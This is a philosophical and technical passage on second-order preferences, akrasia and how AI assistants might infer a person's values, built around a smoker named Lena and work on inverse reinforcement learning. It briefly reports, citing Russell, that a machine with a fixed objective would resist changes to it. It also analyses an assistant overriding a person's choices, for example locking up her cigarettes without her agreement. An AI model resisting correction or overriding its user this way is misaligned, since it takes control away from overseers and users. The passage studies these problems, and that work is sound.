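Economists have a practical reason to prefer Lewis's simpler view, because they already have a theory of preferences and would rather not add a theory of value judgments. Second-order preferences could also solve a problem for them. In standard economic models of rational addiction, forcing an addict to quit can't make her better off, since she always consumes what she prefers. So an economist who wants to justify restrictions on tobacco has to point to the harm smokers do to others.

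The economist David George argued in *Preference Pollution* (2001) that markets often leave people with preferences they would rather not have, and he proposed judging their welfare by their second-order preferences instead. Suppose an advertising campaign strengthens Lena's craving, so that she now buys twenty cigarettes a day instead of five at the same price. By the usual measure, she gains more from the market than before, because she wants the product more and gets it. By George's measure, the campaign may have harmed her, because it moved her further from the preference she would like to have. His measure seems to describe what happened to her better, and it doesn't require the economist to decide whether smoking is bad.

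The regress is a problem for this measure too, because a critic can ask why welfare should depend on the second level and not the third. An economist can give a more modest answer than Frankfurt's. If Lena prefers to prefer abstaining, is glad to have that second-order preference, and so on upwards, then using any higher level would give the same result as using the second. Stopping at the second level therefore does no harm, and it avoids asking people questions they can barely understand.

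This answer fails when each level of desire opposes the one below it. The philosopher A. C. W. Bethel describes someone who desires Porsches and wants to be rid of that desire, but concludes that he ought to try to get rid of the second-order desire instead, because it is spoiling his fun. By his second-order preference, he would be better off without the taste for Porsches, but on reflection he thinks he would be better off without the scruple. Lena is in the same position if she has come to think her guilt is a relic of a severe upbringing. The measure works well for people who regret their appetites, but badly for people who wish they didn't feel that regret. The disagreement about whether to cure Lena's craving or her guilt is largely a disagreement about which kind of person she is.

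### Bruckner: what a second-order preference is a reason for

So far the dispute has been about authority in general. Donald Bruckner, in 2011, asked something narrower, namely what a second-order preference gives a person reason to *do*. Alfred Mele had suggested that a decision theory could let higher-order preferences trump the lower-order preferences that compete with them. Bruckner argued that they don't, and his argument works roughly like this for Lena:

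1. Preferring *x* to *y* gives a person a reason to act in ways that get her *x* rather than *y*.
2. Lena's second-order preference ranks two states of her preferences. It doesn't rank smoking and abstaining.
3. It therefore gives her a reason to act in ways that would make her prefer abstaining, or keep her preferring it.
4. Abstaining this evening would not change what she prefers.
5. So her second-order preference gives her no reason to abstain this evening, and it can't trump the reason her first-order preference gives her to smoke.

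Bruckner also rejects a weaker view, on which a second-order preference only adds some weight to the first-order preference it favors. The same argument counts against this view, because if Lena's second-order preference gives her no reason to abstain tonight, it can't add weight to her preference for abstaining. But he thinks it does give her a reason to join a program that would cure her craving.

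He proposes to put second-order preferences into the same ordering as all other preferences, so that a person ranks combinations of what she prefers and what she does. The invented numbers in Jeffrey's example already have this form. While Lena has the craving, smoking is worth 4 to her and abstaining is worth 1, but abstaining without the craving would be worth 10. Suppose a treatment has an even chance of removing the craving by this evening, but reduces the value of either outcome by 2. If it fails she will smoke, so its expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 − 2 = 5, which is better than the 4 she would get from simply smoking.

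A defender of second-order preferences can deny that abstaining tonight would leave Lena's preferences unchanged. Aristotle thought that people acquire their characters by repeated action. If he is right, each evening of abstinence may weaken her craving a little, and her second-order preference then gives her some reason to abstain. But that reason would disappear if she were going to die tomorrow, and a person can think she should abstain tonight without thinking that this depends on her having many more nights.

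A better objection is to Bruckner's claim that Lena's second-order preference doesn't rank smoking and abstaining. The claim is true of a wish to have a certain preference, but Frankfurt's volitions concern which desire determines action. If Lena wants her desire to abstain to determine what she does tonight, she can't get what she wants by smoking. Some economists also define second-order preferences in terms of behavior. *Preference over preferences*, which develops a formal model of preferences about the act of choosing, defines preferring a preference as preferring to *behave as if* one held it. Bruckner's argument doesn't apply to second-order preferences in that sense, because they are directly about conduct.

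This defense defines the second-order preference by the behavior it favors, which makes "Lena prefers to behave as if she preferred abstaining" hard to distinguish from "Lena prefers to abstain". The latter contradicts her first-order preference for smoking. To avoid the contradiction, we would need to say that she prefers abstaining in one sense and smoking in another, most obviously that she judges abstaining to be better but is inclined to smoke. Bruckner distinguishes a mere second-order preference from a fully reflective judgment about one's first-order preferences, and his argument denies authority only to the mere preference.

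### Pérez Carballo: preferring the preferences one has

Alejandro Pérez Carballo made a more radical criticism in 2018. He argued that plausible assumptions rule out Jeffrey's reluctant smoker, because a minimally rational agent must prefer the first-order preferences she actually has. Three premises are enough to reach a conclusion of that kind:

1. Lena cares about which preferences she has only because of what they would lead her to do.
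2. Whichever preference she has, she acts on it.
3. She compares the resulting actions by her present first-order preference.

Suppose the utility function *u* represents her present preference, with *u*(smoke) = 4 and *u*(abstain) = 1. If she goes on preferring to smoke, she will smoke, so that preference is worth 4 to her. If she came to prefer abstaining, she would abstain, so that preference is worth 1. She therefore prefers preferring to smoke.

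The result doesn't depend on the numbers or on there being only two options. Let *x* be the option that her present preference, *u*, ranks highest, and *y* the option that some other preference would lead her to choose. Then *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*), so switching preferences can never look like an improvement to her, and it looks like a loss whenever *y* is worse by *u*. Russell similarly argues that a capable machine with a fixed objective would resist having it changed, since any change could only make things worse by that objective.

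The easiest premise to give up is that Lena cares about her preferences only for what they lead to. In Jeffrey's example, she values abstaining without the craving far more than abstaining with it, because the craving turns a pleasant evening into a struggle. Caring about that difference is not irrational. Continent Lena is an even clearer case, because she abstains either way and a change of preference would only spare her the struggle.

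But suppose she cares only about what she does. She could still reject the premise that she compares the actions by her first-order preference, and compare them by her judgment instead. If *j* stands for how good she judges each action to be, then *j*(abstain) > *j*(smoke), and she prefers to prefer abstaining because that preference would lead her to do what she judges better. The unwilling addict can reason in the same way. But then his second-order preference only restates his judgment about taking the drug, so it would carry no extra authority.

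If "preference" means inclination, the premise that people act on whichever preference they have is false of people in conflict. Lena, for example, can be inclined to smoke and still abstain. A theorist could keep the premise by defining "preference" as whatever ends up moving her, but this is the revealed-preference reading, and it removes the conflict that the second level was supposed to represent.

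The two formal criticisms suggest that when a second-order preference seems to give Lena a reason to abstain *tonight*, the reason comes from a judgment about tonight. They don't show that second-order preferences are incoherent or useless. A person can want to be rid of a craving for its own sake, and that is a good reason to help her get rid of it.

### When the judgment is at fault

If the authority belongs to Lena's better judgment, and her second-order preference is only a sign of it, then an assistant that learned her judgment could support it against her inclinations. Two literary characters make supporting judgment against inclination look like a bad general rule.

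In Aristotle's example, Neoptolemus resolves to tell a lie but abandons his resolution because of how he feels, as akratic people do. Aristotle denies that he is akratic, because the pleasure he acted for, that of telling the truth, was noble, and only people who act for a shameful pleasure are akratic. This definition keeps a good action from counting as akratic, but it requires an observer to know which pleasures are shameful.

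Modern philosophers more often discuss Huckleberry Finn. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has absorbed the morality of a slaveholding society and believes that helping Jim means stealing from Jim's owner, who never did Huck any harm. He resolves to turn Jim in. When two men looking for runaway slaves give him the chance, he can't do it, and he tricks them into thinking there is smallpox on the raft. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong and blames his upbringing for making him too weak to do right.

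Arpaly calls this inverse akrasia, which means doing the right thing against one's own judgment. She thinks Huck deserves praise because he acts on the considerations that make it right to help Jim. On her reading, Huck has spent weeks with Jim and has come to respond to him as a person and a friend, even though he never puts this into a principle. His mistake is in his judgment that helping Jim is wrong. She therefore rejects the reading on which Huck is merely soft-hearted and earns no credit for an action that was only lucky.

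By Watson's test, Huck's "judgment" is probably one of his real values and not just an acculturated attitude, even though his guilt is certainly a product of his upbringing. Watson defines a person's values by what he would say in a cool and honest moment, and if someone calmly asked Huck what a decent person should do about a runaway slave, he would probably give the slaveholders' answer. That is a terrible value, so a judgment can reflect the person's own standpoint and still be false.

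Huck and akratic Lena each judge one action better but are inclined to do another, and do it. Lena should probably change her inclination to fit her judgment, but Huck should change his judgment. The judgment can also be at fault in less dramatic cases, such as Arpaly's example of Emily and her chemistry PhD.

### Which attitude has to give way?

Perhaps Huck is irrational even though he acts well. Many philosophers think that rationality requires people to intend to do what they believe they ought to do. John Broome argued in 1999 that we can read requirements of this kind in two ways. Write *B* for "Lena believes that she ought to abstain" and *I* for "she intends to abstain":

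- wide scope: rationality requires that (if *B*, then *I*);
- narrow scope: if *B*, then rationality requires that *I*.

The two readings differ in how much the requirement covers. On the narrow-scope reading, if Lena believes she ought to abstain, rationality requires her to intend to abstain. That conclusion doesn't follow on the wide-scope reading, which Broome favored, because rationality forbids only the combination of believing she ought to abstain and not intending to. She can avoid the combination by forming the intention or by giving up the belief, and the requirement doesn't specify which.

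Huck's case shows why someone might prefer the wide-scope reading. On the narrow-scope reading, his false belief that he ought to turn Jim in is enough for rationality to require him to intend to do so. On the wide-scope reading, he can become coherent either by forming that intention or by giving up the belief.

Niko Kolodny replied in 2005 that the two ways of resolving the mismatch are not equally rational. Lena can reason from "I ought to abstain" to an intention to abstain, but she can't reason from "I don't intend to abstain" to "It isn't true that I ought to." If she gave up her belief on that basis, she would be rationalizing. Kolodny concluded that as long as she holds the belief, the rational response is to form the intention. This doesn't commit him to saying that Huck has a good reason to betray Jim, because he distinguishes what rationality requires of people from what they have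 reason to do.

Kolodny's asymmetry is real, but it shows only that the mismatch is a bad reason for giving up a judgment, not that judgments should always take priority. Huck could reconsider his beliefs about Jim, property and the people who taught him right from wrong, and give up his judgment because he saw that it was false. Lena could likewise discover that one cigarette a year does her little harm.

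Broome's defenders can accept all this, because they treat the requirement as a condition on a person's attitudes at one time and reasoning as a process she goes through. A rule about which combinations of attitudes are coherent can be symmetrical even if only some ways of revising an incoherent combination are good reasoning. *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden 2018) formalizes this separation and asks whether reasoning can lead people to attitudes that satisfy such requirements, including intentions that aren't akratic.

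The requirement is also narrower than the conflict Lena's assistant has to deal with. Continent Lena believes she ought to abstain and intends to, so she satisfies the requirement on either reading, however badly she wants the cigarette. The requirement therefore gives nobody a reason to cure her craving.

A similar question arises about what an AI agent believes. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) considers an agent that concludes from sound reasoning that a piece of software has a security flaw. A reliable evaluator then warns, wrongly in this case, that investigations like this one are usually defective. The agent accepts the warning and judges its conclusion unjustified, but goes on believing it. The wide-scope requirement forbids this combination but doesn't settle whether the agent should give up the belief or the judgment. A designer who programs the agent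 to drop any conclusion it judges unjustified goes beyond the requirement.

Agolli uses an invented example to show that the answer can be bad even if the agent's judgments about itself are usually right. In a thousand cases, the agent reaches a conclusion and receives a warning, and 900 of the conclusions are ill-founded. The agent has an internal signal that its self-assessment can't use. The signal is present in 95 of the 100 well-founded cases and 45 of the 900 ill-founded ones, and the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present. Its self-assessment uses separate evidence and classifies 920 of the thousand conclusions correctly.

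In 101 cases, the agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, and in 57 of those the conclusion is well-founded. A self-assessment that is right 92 percent of the time is therefore wrong in most of the cases where it would overrule the agent. Those cases aren't typical, because in each of them something else in the agent opposes the self-assessment. By contrast, suppose another agent believes that a company paid an invoice twice, even though it correctly judges that the evidence doesn't support this. That agent should drop the belief. Nobody could distinguish the two agents by the conflict alone.

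Agolli acknowledges that no study has yet found a signal of this kind that tracks the soundness of an AI's reasoning, so the example shows only a possibility. It also concerns beliefs rather than cravings. But the point about selection also applies to people whose inclinations respond to something their judgments miss. Emily's judgment may be reliable about most things but unreliable about the PhD, where it has conflicted with years of restlessness and sadness. Her restlessness is evidence about whether chemistry suits her. Lena's craving is mostly evidence that she has been smoking, so its persistence is a much weaker reason to doubt her judgment.

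## 2000 to 2018: Learning preferences from people who act against their judgment

Philosophers label the craving, the judgment and the second-order preference in their examples. Lena's assistant has only a record of what she does and says, so it has to infer her inclination and her judgment before it can support either one.

### From behavior to reward

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the basic problem in their 2000 paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. The machine then works out a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an observed policy and infers a reward function that would explain it.

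To do this, the machine needs an assumption about how rewards lead people to act. Ng and Russell assumed that the person acts optimally. A reward function then explains Lena's behavior if she couldn't have collected more of that reward by acting differently. Many reward functions pass this test. For instance, if every action earns zero, every policy is optimal, so the zero reward fits whatever she does. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that Ng and Russell already acknowledged this ambiguity.

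The ambiguity doesn't always matter. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm that performs nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's own reward, even though it may never recover that reward. That is enough for a machine copying a skilled driver. But Lena is not good at abstaining, so an assistant that matched her performance would choose a cigarette for her on most evenings.

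People also make mistakes, so researchers usually assume that they choose *approximately* optimally. In the standard version, called Boltzmann rationality or noisy rationality, better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(action) ∝ exp(*β* × value of the action)

The number *β* represents how reliably the person picks the best option. At *β* = 0 she chooses at random, and as *β* grows she gets closer to always picking the best one.

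Suppose Lena smokes on 27 evenings out of 30, and let *β* = 1. The odds that she smokes are nine to one, so the estimated difference in value is ln 9, or about 2.2, in favor of smoking. The method treats the three evenings when she abstained as slips. If she had abstained only once, the estimate would be ln 29, or about 3.4. So the more often Lena fails to do what she thinks best, the stronger the preference for smoking that an assistant using this method will infer.

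Watching her for longer doesn't help. Random errors cancel out over many evenings, but a craving that comes back every evening biases her choices in the same direction each time. After a year, the assistant would be more confident in the same conclusion, and it would also predict what she does in the evenings very well.

### Preferences that reverse

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, motivate their work with a case very like Lena's, in which someone smokes every day while wishing to quit. They note that a model can predict this person well and still fail to identify what the person values. They therefore model two systematic sources of error, false beliefs and time inconsistency, instead of treating every departure from the optimum as random noise. A time-inconsistent person makes plans and later abandons them.

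The usual formal model of time inconsistency is hyperbolic discounting, in which the value people place on a reward falls along a hyperbolic curve as the delay grows. In a simple version, a reward *d* days away has a present value of reward / (1 + *d*). Suppose that a cigarette is worth 6 to Lena when she smokes it, and that abstaining is worth 10 to her three days later, when she goes for a long walk with clear lungs.

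| When she compares them | Cigarette | Abstaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the cigarette in her hand | 6 / 1 = 6 | 10 / 4 = 2.5 |
| Ten days ahead | 6 / 11 ≈ 0.55 | 10 / 14 ≈ 0.71 |

Ten days ahead, Lena plans to abstain, but with the cigarette in her hand she would rather smoke, even though only the date has changed. The values of smoking and abstaining are equal when 6 / (1 + *t*) = 10 / (4 + *t*), where *t* is the number of days until the cigarette. This gives *t* = 3.5, so her preference reverses three and a half days before the cigarette.

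If Lena discounted exponentially instead, multiplying the value of a reward by some factor *γ* for each day of delay, she would do what she had planned, whether that was smoking or abstaining. She would be comparing 6*γ*^*t* with 10*γ*^(*t*+3), and *t* cancels out, so her preference would not change as the rewards got closer.

Hyperbolic discounting can therefore explain Holton's smoker, who always prefers to quit soon and always prefers to smoke the next cigarette first. But it doesn't quite model akrasia in Davidson's sense. Davidson's akratic still judges at the moment of action that she should abstain, whereas a hyperbolic discounter has only one ranking at any given moment, and this evening it puts smoking first. She looks more like the version of Lena who resolved on Sunday to quit and no longer cared by Tuesday. The model contains a standing judgment only if we interpret the undiscounted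 rewards, 10 for abstaining and 6 for smoking, as what she really values. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted rewards as the person's preferences, but the mathematics doesn't require this.

Discounting also doesn't settle how a person plans, since that depends on whether she foresees her own reversals. Evans and colleagues distinguish two types of agent:

- A Naive agent assumes that her future self will value things as she does now. Lena buys a packet on Monday, sure that she will leave it unopened all week.
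- A Sophisticated agent predicts her future choices correctly. Lena knows what she will do with a packet in the house, so she doesn't buy one.

Both agents choose by the exponential rule above and divide future rewards by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures how steeply the agent discounts and *d* is the delay before the reward. They differ in how they simulate their later decisions. The Naive agent assumes her later self will still measure delays from today, while the Sophisticated agent correctly assumes her later self will measure them from the time of the later decision.

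### Donuts and vegetarian food

Evans and colleagues tested these ideas in a small grid of streets with a Vegetarian Cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Each restaurant gives some reward on arrival and some a step later, so the donut store can be tempting up close even when another restaurant is better overall.

Alice takes the shortest path towards the Vegetarian Cafe but stops at the second donut store on the way. A simple preference for donuts doesn't explain her route, since the first donut store was nearer, and neither does a preference for vegetables, since she would have kept walking to the cafe. The Naive model explains it, because she set out for the cafe without foreseeing that she would give in. Beth has similar preferences but is Sophisticated, so she takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donut store.

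The algorithm uses Bayesian inference over many possible agents, each with its own preferences, beliefs, discount rate, noise level and type (Naive, Sophisticated or not discounting). It weights each agent by how probable the observed path would be for that agent. Given Alice's path, either her noise level is very high or she is Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the cafe more than the donut store, or she wouldn't have set out for the cafe, but not much more, or she wouldn't have given in.

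In one example, an agent visits the donut store in two of three episodes and makes the long detour to the cafe in the third. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the detour as noise. The model of Evans and colleagues assigns a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe.

Alice is a figure in a grid, so nobody can check whether she prefers vegetables. Evans and colleagues instead compared the algorithm's inferences with those of people who saw the same paths.

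- In the first experiment, 120 people rated explanations of Alice's or Beth's path, after seeing two earlier episodes that suggested a preference for the cafe. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.
- In the second, 31 people explained Alice's path in their own words and 40 explained Beth's, without any earlier episodes. They more often mentioned false beliefs (perhaps Alice didn't know about the nearer donut store) or simple preferences than temptation. The algorithm picked out the same three leading explanations as the participants did.
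- In the third, 50 people saw the three episodes with two visits to the donut store, and 54 percent of their answers favored the cafe.

The third result is weaker than it may sound, because the reported 95 percent interval of plus or minus 7 points includes an even split, and the share of people who give an answer is a different quantity from the probability that an algorithm gives it. But the experiment does count against the idea that people infer preferences only from the most frequent choice. If they did, nearly everyone should have said donuts. The second experiment qualifies the first, because it suggests that people think of temptation more readily once they know what someone prefers.

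Lena's equivalent of Beth's detour is throwing the packet away in the morning. An assistant using Evans and colleagues' model can infer from this that she values abstaining but will smoke if a cigarette is within reach, so hiding the packet is helpful and leaving it on the table is not. But if she smokes every evening and never does anything in advance to stop herself, the assistant cannot tell whether she is a steep discounter who values abstaining or a contented smoker.

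The model also contains no second-order preferences. It has one set of rewards and a bias, and Evans and colleagues decided beforehand which features of the agent would count as bias. If the assistant infers Lena's wish to quit only from the detours she makes, it learns nothing when she says "I wish I didn't want this."

### Armstrong's bias term

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed in 2016 that an AI should model second-order preferences directly. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, he lists cases that seem hard to describe as true preferences plus noise. People procrastinate when they would generally rather get on with things, they are prejudiced without wanting to be, and addicts want to stay addicted although they would never have chosen to become addicted. Assistance games don't settle these cases, because they assume that the human knows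 the true reward. If what Lena says conflicts with what she does, the machine could reasonably take either one as what she wants.

Armstrong's model starts from revealed preferences and adds a term for bias, which depends entirely on the person's higher-order preferences. Something counts as a bias only if the person regards it as one, at some level. He describes two kinds of second-order preference that would determine the term:

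- An *unendorsed factor* is something that influences a person's decisions although she doesn't want it to, such as a prejudice.
- A *decision desideratum* is a property that she wants her decisions to have but that they lack, such as consistency from one day to the next.

Suppose Lena's choices imply a value of 6 for smoking and 4 for abstaining, and her craving accounts for 3 of the 6. If she disowns the craving, the correction lowers the value of smoking to 3, and the assistant should help her abstain. If she instead disowns her guilt, which accounts for 2 of the 4, the correction lowers the value of abstaining to 2, and the assistant should help her enjoy the cigarette. The model is attractive because Lena, rather than the programmer, decides which of her motives is the bias.

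It works this way only if second-order preferences take priority over first-order ones. Armstrong thinks we might want to weigh the levels against each other but says it isn't clear how, so he simply assumes "that higher order preferences take precedence over all lower order preferences". His own examples show why this is a substantial assumption.

In one example, Armstrong says that a desire to stop procrastinating is good, but not if acting on it would reduce one's imagination too much. If the second-order preference always wins, the assistant should eliminate the user's procrastination, whatever that does to her imagination. Armstrong suggests that a third-order preference for imagination could overrule part of the second-order one. But strict priority gives no basis for overruling only part of it, because that requires weighing imagination against punctuality.

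Armstrong's other example starts from the principle that a choice between two options shouldn't depend on a third option that isn't taken, which many people would endorse. He illustrates it with a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie over blueberry, then switched to blueberry when he heard there was also cherry. Most of us would want to avoid such a silly way of deciding. But a polite guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake violates the same principle. Offered a large, a medium and a small slice, she takes the medium one, but if someone else has already taken the large slice, she takes the small one. Her choice between medium and small depends on whether the large slice is there, so by the priority rule her politeness is a bias that the AI should correct.

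Armstrong answers that a third-order preference would endorse the politeness over the principle. That gives the right result, but the guest probably never had a third-order preference before someone described the case to her. She considers the cake, judges that taking the second-largest slice is reasonable, and concludes that her principle was too broad. Her judgment resolves the conflict, and the third-order preference only reflects it. Likewise, Lena's second-order preference seemed to give her a reason to abstain tonight, but the reason came from her judgment.

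Huckleberry Finn is a harder case for the proposal. He regards his sympathy for Jim as a weakness and wishes he could do what he thinks is right. His sympathy is therefore an unendorsed factor, and an AI following Armstrong's model would subtract it and help him turn Jim in. Huck has no third-order preference that would prevent this, because he never questions the morality he was brought up with. Armstrong presents the model as rough and recommends staying close to the preferences about preferences that people feel most strongly, but Huck strongly wishes to do what he thinks is right.

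People's second-order preferences can also depend on facts they are wrong about. The later post *conditional meta preferences* treats such preferences as generally conditional. For example, someone might want to hold a belief only if doing so didn't lead to disasters. Similarly, Lena might want to lose her craving only if smoking is harming her. In that case the assistant can't determine the bias term by asking her whether she disowns the craving, since the answer depends partly on the state of her lungs.

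The assistant also can't always discover a second-order preference without helping to create it. Armstrong suggested it could avoid manipulating people by working only from data it can't influence, such as Lena's behavior over the past year. But behavior doesn't fully reveal what she disowns, and if the assistant asks what she would have endorsed, its choice of questions can affect her answer.

He develops this problem in *Humans are not agents*. A man doesn't want to live beyond a hundred, but every year he wants to live until the next. Whoever arranges his diary must introduce him to one of two philosophers. One will persuade him to follow his long-term preference, the other his short-term one, and he will keep that view whoever he meets later. Asking what he would want on reflection doesn't help, because the answer depends on which philosopher he meets first. Lena's assistant faces the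 same problem if she hasn't decided how she feels about her craving and it must suggest dinner with either her doctor or her most easygoing friend.

### Why behavior cannot separate values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an assistant can't infer both Lena's rewards and her mistakes from her behavior alone, no matter how much data it has. If it could, it wouldn't have to rely on her second-order preferences, or assume that she chooses well or makes a particular kind of mistake.

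Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by her reward function, *R*, and her planner, *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all her rationality, biases and bad habits. If *π* is the policy she actually follows, a pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with her behavior when *p*(*R*) = *π*. To make the machine's task as easy as possible, they assume it is given *π* exactly, so it can predict what she would do in every situation.

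Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes them compatible. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces *π*. This planner fits Lena's behavior whether she loves smoking, hates it or cares only about stamps.

That planner is ridiculous, but many others fit too, including some that aren't. Suppose that Lena smokes on most evenings, throws the packet away in the morning and says she ought to quit. At least five pairs fit this behavior:

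| What she values | How she decides | What follows for the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstaining | Sensibly in the morning, impulsively when a cigarette is near | Help her quit |
| Smoking | Sensibly in the evening, under the influence of borrowed guilt in the morning | Relieve her guilt |
| At each moment, whatever she does then | Perfectly | Let her carry on |
| Nothing | By following a fixed routine | Do anything |
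| At each moment, the opposite of what she does | As badly as possible | Frustrate her at every turn |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. The third is in effect an extreme revealed-preference reading, in which Lena wants to throw the packet away in the morning, wants to smoke in the evening, and is never wrong about either. The first two are the serious candidates. In the first, Lena is an impulsive person who values abstaining. In the second, she is a rational smoker who has picked up someone else's guilt. These two pairs assign opposite values to smoking, but they predict the same things about everything Lena will ever do or say, because saying that she ought to quit is also something she does.

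Both pairs give each observation the same probability, so a Bayesian assistant that starts with even odds between them still has even odds after ten years. An assistant that assumes Lena usually chooses what she prefers becomes confident within a couple of evenings, but only because it has assumed a planner. If it assumed that she usually chooses what she *doesn't* prefer, it would become just as confident in the opposite conclusion.

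### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists face a similar problem, since infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and they usually deal with it by preferring simpler theories. Armstrong and Mindermann make the surprising argument that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

1. Any compatible pair determines Lena's policy, because we can apply the planner to the reward function and read off *π*. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than *π* itself.
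2. The degenerate pairs consist of *π* plus a few extra instructions, such as "reward whatever *π* does". They are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.
3. If (*p*, *R*) is compatible, then so is the pair in which Lena has the opposite rewards and does the worst she can by them where she previously did the best. This pair needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so it's about equally simple.
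4. A *reasonable* pair has to specify how biased Lena is in each situation, and that takes information that isn't in *π*.

The first three steps hold as long as the programming language can express these basic operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out how detailed human biases are and how much people disagree about what is irrational, both between and within cultures. Even one person's answers can change with the order of the questions. This is a reason not to let Lena decide which of her motives is the mistake, since her answer might change between morning and evening.

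One could require that a planner be good at getting what it aims for, since evolution is unlikely to produce a creature that ignores or systematically defeats its own goals. This would exclude the degenerate pairs whose planner follows a fixed routine or decides as badly as possible, but it would leave both serious candidates. A person who is occasionally impulsive and a person who is occasionally guilt-ridden are both fairly good at getting what they want.

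Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from facts alone. They don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless, since people do it every day and often agree. To agree, people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they didn't get from observing behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. One such assumption might be that people who arrange in advance to be stopped usually do want to be stopped.

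This makes the restaurant experiments look more valuable. If we need the assumptions people share when they interpret each other, comparing an algorithm with human judges is a sensible way to find them. But people who agree about donuts may still disagree about Lena. Someone who thinks guilt about small pleasures is usually left over from bad parenting would choose the second row of the table, and a doctor would probably choose the first.

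Looking inside a person might also help. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and calling instead of folding. She might want to win his money and think from the cards that her hand is better. Or she might want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confident manner that *his* hand is better. She calls in both cases, but the steps of her algorithm would show which explanation is right if we knew what each step represented. The steps in a brain aren't labeled, and even if a scan of Lena's brain clearly labeled one process "craving", another "guilt" and a third "belief that I should abstain", we would still need an assumption about which of them expresses what she values.

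### When the machine corrects the person

The choice between the two serious candidates matters more if the assistant can make decisions for Lena. Suppose it settles on the first, with abstaining worth 10 to her and smoking worth 6, and she smokes on four evenings out of five. If the assistant doesn't intervene, she averages 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8 per evening. If it locks up the cigarettes, she gets 10, so by its own objective it should lock them up whether or not she agrees.

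Armstrong and Mindermann derive this conclusion in general terms. Whenever a person isn't fully rational, a machine that maximizes her reward can gain by overriding her choices. By their definition, a machine overrides someone when it puts her in a situation where her own behavior serves her reward badly. They admit that this definition has no natural baseline, and under it, failing to make Lena perfectly rational also counts as overriding her. They also note that their framework doesn't yet capture ideas like self-determination, so it can't represent that Lena might want to decide about the cigarette herself.

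If the second candidate is right, and smoking is worth 10 and abstaining 6, Lena gets 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 when left alone and 6 when the cigarettes are locked up. Locking them up therefore loses 3.2 per evening if the second candidate is right, and gains 3.2 if the first is. Its expected value is positive exactly when the assistant thinks the first candidate is more likely than the second, and watching her can't change those probabilities.

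### What later work has added

By 2019, Armstrong no longer gave higher-order preferences strict priority. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he says that both stated and revealed preferences can be wrong. He locates a person's actual preferences in the mental models she uses when she thinks of one outcome as better than another. This is the kind of normative assumption that the impossibility result requires. An AI would then combine the preferences in these models using default rules, which the person's preferences about her preferences could override.

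By default, Armstrong's procedure adds up preferences about the world. It combines preferences about one's own identity, which he thinks are more fragile, in a way that avoids losing too much of any of them. Lena's wish to be a non-smoker would presumably get this protection. The defaults exist so that the procedure always reaches an answer, so if Lena has no strong view about how to resolve her conflict, the defaults resolve it for her.

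Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied how much an observer can learn about people's preferences when the kind of mistake is already known, including when people discount hyperbolically. In their example, buying a gym membership is worth −1, exercising is worth −16, and the benefits afterwards are worth 30, with anything *t* steps away multiplied by 1 / (1 + *t*). Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it's worth doing. At the gym door, exercising and its benefits are together worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises, a naive person buys the membership and goes home, and a sophisticated person never buys it. All three would act the same way if they discounted exponentially, but here it isn't obvious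 which one is choosing well.

Their main result is that even unlimited data on behavior generally leaves the reward too ambiguous to work out what the person would do if she discounted differently. Suppose Lena turns down an appointment at a clinic for smokers, and the assistant knows she discounts tomorrow's rewards by half. Perhaps the effort is worth −6 to her today and the benefit is worth 10 tomorrow, for a total of −6 + 5 = −1. Or perhaps the effort is worth −1.5 and the benefit 1, for a total of −1.5 + 0.5 = −1. She would turn down the appointment in both cases. Without discounting, the first appointment is worth 4 and she should go, while the second is worth −0.5 and she shouldn't.

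The assistant could offer her an appointment in ten days' time. With rewards divided by 1 + *d*, the first comes to −6/11 + 10/12, which is positive, and the second to −1.5/11 + 1/12, which is negative. Her answer would therefore distinguish the two possibilities, as long as the appointment is worth the same to her whenever she books it. Asking people to choose in advance is a good way to learn about their biases, but it requires this extra assumption, and it doesn't tell the assistant whether to side with Lena when she books the appointment or when she wants to cancel it.

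The most recent addition comes from Russell's group at Berkeley. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier models of people's mistakes mostly treated their behavior as fixed, although people often choose badly because they are still finding out what they like. Someone who ends up loving thrillers may first watch a lot of romances. In the paper, an observer sees what the learner does but not the rewards she gets, and has to estimate those rewards while she is still learning.

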